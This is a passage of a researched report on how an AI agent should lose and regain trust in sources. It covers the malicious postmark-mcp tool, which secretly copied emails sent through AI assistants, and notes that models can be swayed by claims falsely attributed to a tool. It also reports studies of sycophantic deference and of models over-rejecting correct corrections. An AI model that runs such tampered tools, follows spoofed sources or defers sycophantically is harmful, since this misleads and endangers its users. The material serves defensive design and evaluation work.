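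One reader asked why Wikipedia should care about a blogger's personal quarrel. Mitchsavl replied that an operator willing to alter pages in such a dispute might alter many more. This argument is strong when the source is an archive, because people most need its copies when the original page has gone and they have nothing to compare them with. But the decision also had a serious downside. Tom's Hardware estimated that about 15% of the links were irreplaceable, which would be roughly 100,000.

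Another reader objected that this was a single known case of tampering, in unusual circumstances. Mitchsavl replied by citing the operator's earlier misconduct. Editors had blacklisted the site in 2013 over link spamming, unauthorised bots and the way it operated, then lifted the ban in 2016. The 2026 decision applied only to English Wikipedia. French Wikipedia adopted its own ban, but an administrator declined to treat English Wikipedia's decision as sufficient grounds for blocking the site across all Wikimedia projects.

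### New owners and new versions

A source's track record shows how reliable it was during the period the record covers. Wikipedia's editors therefore split their rating of CNET, a technology news site, into three periods, according to TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*. Articles from before October 2020, when Red Ventures bought the site, kept the highest rating. The editors reached no consensus about the next two years, citing lower editorial standards under the new owner. They rated articles from November 2022 onwards generally unreliable because of AI-generated stories.

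CNET changed hands again in October 2024, according to EncycloReader, a site that republishes encyclopedia articles. Under the list's rule, a change in a source doesn't affect the rating of what it published earlier. A new owner, better or worse, can't change the accuracy of articles from 2019 or 2022, so only the new articles need a new assessment.

Software can change much faster than a newspaper. In September 2025, the security company Koi exposed postmark-mcp, a package that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark. Fifteen versions worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every email to the developer's server. Postmark had nothing to do with the package, which was impersonating its official tool.

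Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful, but this one had a much shorter record. The Hacker News (2025) and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) report that the developer uploaded it on September 15 and released the harmful version on September 17. Fifteen clean versions in two days are weak evidence that a tool is safe. Users probably relied more on Postmark's name and on what Koi describes as the developer's convincing public profile.

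A longer record of successful use wouldn't have helped, because the emails still arrived. An agent that scored the tool by whether it sent them would have kept raising its trust score during the theft. Koi caught the change because its software flagged that the new version behaved differently from the old ones.

For ordinary errors, an agent can let part of a record carry over to a new version. Suppose the price feed has given 40 correct answers and then announces a software update. The agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the update has made the old record irrelevant, in which case the feed's score should start again at 0.5. The trust score becomes

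0.95 × 0.976 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.952

That is a small drop, but the agent will react much more strongly to an error. If the first answer after the update is wrong, the chance that the old record no longer applies rises from 5% to about 53%, and trust falls to about 0.63. Without the update, the same error would have lowered trust only to 0.953. A change of owner may justify a larger initial drop in trust. If the agent sees a 50% chance that the old record no longer applies, trust falls to 0.74 before the source has answered anything under its new owner.

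This calculation covers only the accuracy of answers. If a tool can send email or spend money, the agent should find out what a new version does before running it, or stay with the old one. The agent can detect any change to a package on its own computer by checking a fingerprint calculated from the code. It can't fingerprint a service that runs on someone else's computers, and the operator can change that service without announcing a new version, so the agent has to keep sampling the answers.

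OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates the malicious code from version 1.0.16, so an agent working out which emails leaked can limit its search to that version and later ones. The theft is also evidence about the developer, who maintained 31 other packages, according to The Hacker News. Neither The Hacker News nor Koi reports any harm from those packages, but an agent that used one would have good reason to inspect it.

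### How an error should fade

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, an error keeps 0.9^n of its weight after n further answers, so it fades to about a tenth after 22. If the agent stops using the source, there are no further answers and the error never fades. This kind of forgiveness is also easy to exploit, because the 22 answers can be trivial ones.

If errors fade with time instead, a source can return even when nobody is using it. Under Cairn's half-life of three days, an error falls to a tenth of its weight in about ten days. But time alone doesn't fix the source, and its correct answers fade too. Suppose the feed's 40 correct answers and one error all date from the same day. Ten days later they count as about 4 correct answers and 0.1 of an error, and the trust score has fallen from 0.953 to 0.82, although the agent has learned nothing new about the feed.

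Wikipedia's list treats the passage of time only as a reason to look again. It marks a verdict as stale if editors haven't discussed the source on their noticeboard for four calendar years. Editors should still assume that the verdict holds unless circumstances seem to have changed. An agent could recheck sources in the same way on a shorter schedule, by checking a few answers from each source it has stopped using.

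Proof of repair is a better reason to restore trust than either kind of fading, if it includes something the agent can test. Suppose the feed's operator publishes a correction saying that motor prices stopped updating on Tuesday because an import failed, and that the operator fixed this on Friday. If so, the feed's prices from before Tuesday should match old invoices, and today's prices should be right. Suppose also that the fault made half the motor prices wrong, while a working feed is wrong 2% of the time. Five correct motor prices in a row are then 29 times as likely if the fault is fixed (0.98^5 = 0.904) as if it remains (0.5^5 = 0.031). An agent that began at even odds can now be 97% sure of the repair. It can then leave the faulty period out of the record and return to the old score, whereas plain counting would require another 41 correct answers to get there.

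A notice that only announces a fix gives the agent much less to test. But the agent shouldn't lower its trust every time a source publishes a correction, because that would favour sources that hide their mistakes. In Wikipedia's list, a reputation for correcting errors is one mark of a generally reliable source.

None of this is much use against a strategic feed, whose operator can write a convincing correction and then pass all five tests.

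### How people forgive

People also seem to treat mistakes and dishonesty differently. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentioned an allegation that the accountant had filed a tax return understating a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a lapse of competence, and others that she had done it on purpose, a lapse of integrity. She then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

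An apology generally restored more trust than a denial after the competence allegation, but less after the integrity allegation. This pattern appeared in three of the five measures of trust, including whether the students would hire her. Neither response brought trust back to the level that a separate group had reported before hearing the allegation.

Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. Even a good accountant sometimes makes mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to improve is believable. People assume that honest accountants never falsify returns, so admitting to it once is strong evidence of dishonesty, and later good behaviour does little to weaken that evidence. This resembles the reasoning about kinds of source, in which one lie can outweigh forty correct answers.

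In a second experiment with 444 students, an official ruling then found the accountant guilty or innocent. A false denial generally damaged trust more than an honest apology did. But when she was guilty of the integrity lapse, lying about it cost her almost no additional trust on most measures. An agent shouldn't copy this, because a proven false denial is a second lie and should lower trust further.

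Silence may not help a person regain trust either. *Denial and Empathy*, a later study of trust at work, cites research in which people who would neither confirm nor deny an integrity lapse did poorly at repairing trust. Apologies, denials and silence all matter less to an agent than to people. An operator can easily write an apology or a denial, so only the parts that the agent can check should change its trust much.

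### When a long memory does harm

An experiment from May 2026 seems to count against having an agent keep every record it can, which would be the right policy if its errors of judgement came from too little evidence. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play four games with each other for up to 500 rounds. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The models could see between 0 and 80 earlier rounds.

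Most models betrayed each other most of the time when they could see no past rounds, and they usually cooperated far more when they could see two. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the models saw more rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its Prisoner's Dilemma choices when it could see two rounds and in 20.6% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

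Cooperation fell because of what the models remembered, not how much text they had to read. In one of the games, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 remembered rounds with invented records of cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. Reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where this effect was largest for Llama-3.3-70B, the model cooperated every time when it had to choose immediately, but 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. After the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, it cooperated more in all four games, even with 80 rounds of history.

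In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who expects betrayal and betrays first gives the other player a reason to betray too, so forgetting an old betrayal can restart cooperation. Judging information is different, because the price feed doesn't become less accurate when the agent remembers its errors. An agent that weighs old evidence correctly can only gain by keeping it, so the experiment doesn't justify deleting the log.

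Liu and colleagues' work with games may be an argument against showing the whole log to the model. A long list of old errors could influence a language model more than it should, even when the errors are few compared with the correct answers. Liu and colleagues didn't test this with factual sources, but the precaution is easy to implement. Ordinary code can keep the full record and give the model only a current score and a short note on the cause of any serious error. The games are more directly relevant when the source is another agent that reacts to distrust, for example by sharing less.

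### Permanent and temporary bans

A permanent ban makes sense only if nothing the agent could plausibly learn later would change its decision. This is true of a forged document, and of version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, because the code in a released version doesn't change. A website, a company or a live feed can improve, so an agent should usually go no further than a ban with no end date, which it reconsiders if certain evidence appears.

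Even that requires more than a flag. The agent should first confirm independently that the answer was false, for instance with an invoice. It should also have evidence that the falsehood was deliberate, such as an attempt to hide it or a run of errors that all helped the same supplier, and reason to think the operator was responsible, not an intruder. The altered pages on archive.today came close to meeting all three conditions. The $84 price meets only the first, and justifies at most extra checks on large orders or a short suspension that ends with a retest.

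| What the agent has confirmed | What it should distrust | When it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| An isolated slip | Only that answer, though the error counts in the record | No ban needed |
| Stale data | Prices that may have moved since the last update | When the feed gives current dates and passes a few checks |
| A fault in a software update | Answers from that version | When a repaired version passes tests on the affected answers |
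| A break-in at an honest operator | Everything since the break-in | When the operator has fixed the weakness and the agent has rechecked the data |
| Deliberate deception by the operator | Everything the operator controls, wherever a lie could pay | No end date; reopen for a new owner, or proof that someone else was responsible |
| Harmful code in one version of a tool | That version | Never |

An operator can evade a ban if the agent fails to recognise it under another name. Where possible, the agent should therefore attach the ban to something hard to replace, such as a verified company registration, rather than to a web address. It can still use a banned operator's answers, but only if it has confirmed them elsewhere and would act on them regardless of who supplied them.

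## Whether a language model can be left to judge its sources

After the feed gives the wrong motor price, the purchasing agent's operator can let the language model decide how much to trust the feed, or have separate code keep a score and apply a fixed rule. Jøsang and Ismail had little choice but to use a fixed rule when they published their formula in 2002, because no program could read a source's explanation or consider its motives. Language models can now do both, and the companies that make them mostly want them to use their own judgement.

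### The case for judgement

A beta score depends only on the counts of right and wrong answers. It can't reflect that $84 was last week's price, that the supplier pays the feed a commission, or that the feed's operator has published a correction with dates the agent can test. A language model can use such facts as soon as they turn up, while code can use them only if a programmer wrote rules for them in advance.

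Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about anything it gets from tools, documents or searches. For example, Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. If Claude hands parts of a job to copies of itself, it should treat what they return as information, not as instructions. It can also become suspicious of another party's agent that is clearly acting in bad faith.

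Anthropic compares Claude to an experienced professional who is trusted to use judgement rather than follow a rigid checklist, and argues that fixed rules may not cover a situation. The passage on tool results sets no rule for how far trust should fall after an error or what should restore it, so it leaves open whether one false price is clear evidence of a faulty feed or whether it takes ten. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

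OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI wanted models to assume that tool outputs contained untrusted data and to treat any instructions inside them as information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the chain of command, which gives each instruction a level of authority so that a model can resolve conflicts between them. The chain of command helps if the price feed's reply contains an order to ignore the budget, but not if it contains a false price, because a price isn't an instruction.

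The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a way to help models exercise good judgement where their instructions don't cover a case. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, it has a new section on using memories and context from tools, though OpenAI says its deployed models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

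OpenAI (2025) itself pointed out that broad goals can't dictate specific actions in complex cases where the goals conflict. The purchasing agent has such a conflict after every flag, because it should avoid both buying at a false price and wasting its user's money on checks.

### Which models stop checking a reliable partner

Chen measured how six models handled this conflict, using the survival game that one of them played badly. Four agents have to escape from a room with a four-part password. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it sees which teammates have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a password, or spend one of its four coins to see and solve another puzzle. A correct password frees every agent still alive, and they keep their remaining coins.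 A wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a random agent dies.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, the partner, followed a script that set which games it would get wrong. Because a check costs a coin and skipping one can be fatal, Chen treated a drop in checking as a sign of trust. Some models check a lot whoever their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no record of earlier games.

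| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game only | Share of checks aimed at partner, no memory | Same share, partner wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
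| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

The first four models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when their partner was always right. GPT-5.4-mini, which checked little to begin with, cut back less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

The models reacted very differently to a single failure in the first game. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed far more of their checks at the partner that had failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also went back to checking as often as its memoryless version did, even though the partner got the next ten games right. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks across the whole team. Chen describes this as rechecking everyone, which fits Opus better than Sonnet, because Sonnet made the same total number of checks as it did with a perfect partner. Sonnet did check more, 2.9 times a game, when the partner failed in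 games four and five after three good games.

Rechecking everyone makes sense when sources may share a fault. If two price feeds copy the same catalogue, an error in one is a reason to check the other. In Chen's game, the partner's errors had nothing to do with the other agents, so wider checking wasted coins. But the agents had some excuse, because nobody told them when the partner was wrong. They had to infer it from two conflicting answers to the partner's puzzle, or from the death of a volunteer, which could mean any of the four answers was wrong.

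### Two failures together or apart

Chen also varied the timing of two failures. When the partner was wrong in games one and two, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the partner and Opus aimed 53%. When the failures came in games one and five, the shares were 24% and 37%. The total number of checks barely differed, so the timing changed whom the models suspected. But when the partner failed in games four and five, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, less than when the failures were spread out.

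An agent that counts errors would react differently. After 11 games with two failures, the plain beta score is 10/13, or 0.77, whatever order the failures came in. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score is 0.80 if the failures came in games one and two, and 0.79 if they came in games one and five, because the later failure is discounted less.

The models' reaction is partly justified, since two errors in a row suggest a lasting fault. In the earlier example, a second consecutive error raised the chance of such a fault to 86%. But by the same calculation, six correct answers would then lower it to about 10%, and eight to about 3%. In games nine to eleven, with six to eight correct games since the last failure, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at the partner. The agents carried their memory from game to game as a running summary, and Chen suggests that two consecutive failures become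 a firm conclusion that the partner is unreliable, while two separate ones seldom do.

The models also disagreed about whether an early or a later pair of failures was worse. In the last three games, Opus was less suspicious of a partner who had failed in games four and five than of one who had failed in games one and two. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of the partner who had failed later, after building up a good record. This second reaction is easier to defend if the partner might be a strategic source. An operator who replaced one of these models with another would change how the agent revises trust, perhaps without realising it.

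### What hesitation cost

GPT-5.1 kept the most coins in every scenario and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the fewest. Across the scenarios with failures, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks a game, compared with 1.9 for GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents died because nobody had volunteered in 99% of cases, and because a volunteer had used a wrong answer in 1%. An agent can't volunteer in a round it spends checking, so a team that keeps checking loses members even if every answer is right.

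The 99% partly reflects the rules of the game. Failure to volunteer also caused 68% of the deaths among GPT-5.1's agents, so hesitation was dangerous for every model. But in the purchasing agent's work, a day's delay on a box of screws may do no harm. The best policy also depends on how often sources fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.79 coins per agent with a perfect partner, almost as many as GPT-5.1, but between 1.86 and 2.57 when the partner failed. Sonnet averaged only 3.08 with a perfect partner but never fell below 2.40. Someone who tested the two only with reliable sources would pick Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might be the wrong choice if their sources sometimes fail.

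These results come from small samples. Chen ran each pattern of failures ten times per model, the perfect partner five times, and the memoryless version for at least 50 games. Even so, the drop in checking among the first four models is clear, and so is the way GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro targeted the partner. Chen treats the other differences between models as descriptive. The puzzles used one- and two-digit arithmetic, and the partner was scripted, so it couldn't change its behaviour in response to the agents' distrust.

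### Harder to fool or just harder to persuade

A model that rejects most false claims may be good at spotting them, or it may reject most claims, true or false. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with two newer models from Anthropic (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra). They took multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. They varied whether that support came from the user, a stranger, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool.

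The models followed all these sources to some extent, but they followed credible ones more than the user, and the lookup tool especially. Most models gave an answer nearly as much weight when the user merely reported that it came from a tool, which suggests that an attacker could make a claim more persuasive by attributing it to one.

In another test, the researchers described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted its false answer more often when the figure was higher, which is the right direction. On a question with ten options, and with errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a source that is right 20% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer against any other by 2.25. The multiplier is 9 at 50% and 81 at 90%. Shapira and colleagues didn't test whether the models moved by the right amount, and they note that models often depart from Bayes' rule.

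To test whether the models would also accept good corrections, the researchers added questions that a model had first got wrong and suggested the right answer, so that half of all suggestions were correct. Opus 5 looks much harder to mislead than Sonnet 5, since it adopted 21% of users' suggestions while Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

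Those averages limit how well either model could have separated true suggestions from false ones. Opus 5 was over-suspicious in this test, because even if every suggestion it took from a credible source was correct, it rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 was easy to exploit, because even if it accepted every correct suggestion, it also accepted at least 96% of the false ones.

Which fault does more harm depends on how often the source is right. Suppose a source contradicts the agent on 100 questions, one of the two is right each time, and the agent gives way equally often whether the source is right or wrong. If the source is right on 90 of the questions, an agent that gives way 98% of the time ends up with about 88 correct answers, and one that gives way 27% of the time ends up with about 32. If an attacker controls the source and it is right on only 10, the same agents end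 up with about 12 and 68. A test that used only false claims would reveal the harm from giving way too often but not the harm from giving way too rarely.

Adding a general warning to an agent's instructions after it has been fooled may also make it less receptive to credible sources. Shapira and colleagues tested instructions that warned models against deferring to the user but didn't mention other sources. The models deferred less to the user, but they also became less willing to accept suggestions from credible sources. The two effects were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four newer models.

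Deference to users and acceptance of corrections seem to be linked in a model's weights, not just by the wording of an instruction. In two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users and performed about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. So an operator who tries to make an agent less gullible should also measure how many true corrections it now rejects. A rule that applies only to the price feed avoids this side effect because it doesn't change the agent's trust in other sources.

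These models read a description of a source's accuracy in the prompt, so they didn't have to estimate it from the source's past answers or lower their estimate after catching an error.

### Judging a peer by its record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed models how their peers had answered five earlier questions, then showed them the peers' answers to a new one. In the simplest version there were two peers, one always right and the other always wrong.

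Small models seemed to do well after ordinary training, which rewarded only a correct final answer. Qwen 2.5-3B answered 86.5% of a set of mathematics questions correctly when it could read the peers' reasoning. The researchers then swapped the peers' roles, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, but accuracy fell only to 81.1%. Qwen had mostly been judging the new answers and ignoring the record. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

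Zhou and colleagues split the task in two to make the model use the record. In the first stage, the model receives only the record and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. In the second, it receives the summary, the new question and the new answers, but not the record. This split raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7% on coding questions where peers gave only their final answers.

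Training added more when it rewarded the model in the first stage for naming the reliable peer. With peers' final answers only, accuracy was as follows:

| Training | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| One stage, reward for the final answer | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer | 75.7% | 77.0% |
| Two stages, with a further reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 89.2% |

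When the model saw the record and the new answers together, the same extra reward lowered its accuracy to 62.2% on mathematics and 55.4% on coding, because it learned to guess which peer was reliable from the new answers instead of the record. Keeping the two separate therefore matters as much as the reward. A beta score does this by design, since the code updates it without reading the feed's latest argument.

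Without being trained for the task, larger models picked out the most reliable of four peers more than 85% of the time. In a harder test, three of the four peers gave wrong answers with convincing reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly when it saw only the peers' current answers, and 97.8% when it first summarised their records. That result comes from only 90 questions. A second set had 40, so each question in it counts for 2.5 percentage points.

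The contrast between the peers was also unusually sharp. A simple count would immediately separate a peer that is always right from one that is always wrong. After five questions, their beta scores would be 0.86 and 0.14. The price feed, with 40 correct answers and one error, is harder for a model to judge.

Using the record also means a model can be misled when a trusted peer becomes unreliable. When the trusted peer started giving wrong answers and a distrusted one started giving right answers, Gemini 3 Flash's performance with the two-stage method fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that a peer with a good record may later fail or come under an attacker's control. A good summary or count of the record doesn't protect against this, so the agent still has to limit how much it relies on a trusted source for a large order.

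### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) compares code and judgement directly. In its negotiation game, TASMAN, five parties bargain over five issues in a project, such as its budget and location. A deal needs four of the five votes. One party wants the talks to fail and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. The same five parties played a series of 20 games, and the researchers repeated each series ten times.

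After every game, the agents scored one another in one of three ways. In the first, the model reported each party's good and bad acts, and code turned them into a beta score with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the second, the model calculated five fixed measures, such as how often a party's votes contradicted its stated priorities. In the third, the model chose its own criteria. Only the scores carried over to the next game, so the agents couldn't reread old transcripts.

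All three methods found the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game, it had the lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments. After that, the best method depended on the model. In the main version of the game, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur in about 98% of assessments with its own criteria but only 74–77% with the set measures. Grok 4.1 Fast did better with the set measures (95–97%) than with its own criteria (75–89%). Code came second for both models, at 89.5–95.4%, but was the most consistent method across the two. An operator who doesn't know which kind of judgement suits a model, or who expects to change models, has good reason to choose the code.

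The code still depended on the model's reports. Agents recorded far fewer bad acts by the saboteur than good acts by the honest parties, so the saboteur's beta score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it had started, while the honest parties' scores rose to 0.75–0.80. The scores ranked the parties correctly, but a rule that excluded only parties below 0.3 would never have excluded the saboteur.

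The scores alone didn't produce more agreements. The table shows how often Grok agents reached a deal in games with one hard bargainer, an honest party that holds out for better terms. Some agents also received advice on how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

| Scores the agents received | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | – |
| Beta scores from code | 35.5% | 68.5% |
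| Scores from set measures | 37.0% | 58.0% |
| Scores from the model's own criteria | 45.0% | 68.5% |
| The same score for everyone | – | 49.0% |
| Random scores | – | 55.5% |

With advice, agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points compared with agents that had no scores, but no method raised it significantly without the advice. The advice helped much less when the scores were uninformative, either identical or random. When the researchers gave the advice to agents that used the scores from the runs without it, agreement rose to between 61.5% and 66.0%, so most of the gain came from better use of the scores rather than better scores.

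Many talks failed because an honest agent rejected an acceptable deal in the same round as the saboteur. A deal could survive only one rejection, and the saboteur predictably supplied it, so a rejection from anyone else would block the deal. The honest agents who voted no usually knew which party was the saboteur, but they recognized in only 0.8% of cases that their own vote would therefore be decisive. Similarly, a model may see that the price feed's score has fallen to 0.953 without working out that it should now confirm a $100 order.

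The advice didn't work for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when it used its own criteria, but the advice didn't significantly change how often it reached a deal. When its agents refused a deal that their vote would have passed, they ignored or set aside their scores in 74–94% of cases.

Trust in this game also differs from trust in a source of facts, because nobody could check whether a party's demands were true and the saboteur never changed its goal. The results are therefore better evidence that models can fail to act on a score than evidence about which score best describes a price feed.

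### What to leave to the model and what to code

The model should do the work that requires reading, because a programmer would struggle to write rules for all of it in advance. When the supplier's page lists the motor at $97, the model can compare the two listings and find that the feed may have matched a cheaper motor. It can check who benefits from the error and suggest a test that would distinguish between the explanations, such as requesting last week's price from the feed.

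Code should keep the record and do the arithmetic. It should log every answer the agent has checked, note the software version, separate confirmed errors from unconfirmed flags, and apply any forgetting factor. It should also enforce the limits that don't depend on how persuasive a source sounds, such as Singh's ceiling on the reliability of web pages or the largest order the agent may place based on a single feed.

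Code should then turn the score into an instruction. If the model is given only the feed's score of 0.953, it has to weigh the chance of an error against the possible loss and the $3 cost of a check. Code can instead divide the $3 by the chance of an error and instruct the model to confirm any price from the feed when a mistake would lose more than about $65. For the largest orders, code should make the check compulsory, because the Gemini agents in the negotiation often ignored their scores.

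The model and the code have to constrain each other. If the model decides that the $84 price was only stale, the code should accept that explanation only after the feed's dated prices confirm it. Otherwise, a well-written excuse from the feed's operator could clear the feed's record. The model should be able to trigger extra checks when something looks wrong, but only up to a limit, so that planted complaints about an honest feed can't make the agent check everything.

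Better models may reduce the need for code. The best model in Chu and Huang's scenarios seldom chose badly, but it worked from probabilities that a real agent would have to obtain, for example from a log kept by code. A coded rule also stays the same when the operator switches models, which matters because two current models from one company can differ as much as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did.

A coded score is still only as good as the flags the model outputs, so the operator has to audit the flags before relying on the score.

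### The missing test

None of these four studies shows how an agent behaves after catching an otherwise reliable web page or API in a single error. Chen's agents had to infer their partner's mistakes, and Shapira and colleagues stated each source's accuracy in the prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' simplest test, each peer was always right or always wrong. The negotiators in the fourth study had no facts to check.

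A better test could use the purchasing agent's own task. The agent would place 100 orders through a price API that is accurate until after the 40th order, when it gives one false price that the agent can discover from an invoice. In half the runs, the API would stay accurate afterwards, to measure what the agent loses by being too suspicious. In the other half, it would give another false price on a later large order, to measure what the agent loses by forgiving too easily.

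The same language model should run the task in four ways: with no memory of earlier orders, with a full log and its own judgement, with a score computed by code, and with that score plus instructions on when to check. Researchers would record the money lost to false prices, the cost of checks and delays, and the value of good answers the agent ignored. They should also include runs where a misleading invoice makes the agent raise a false alarm even though every price is correct.

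Each version would need far more than ten runs. If half of ten agents bought at the second false price, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. With 100 agents, the range would narrow to about 40–60%, which is enough to detect a large difference between the model's judgement and the code.
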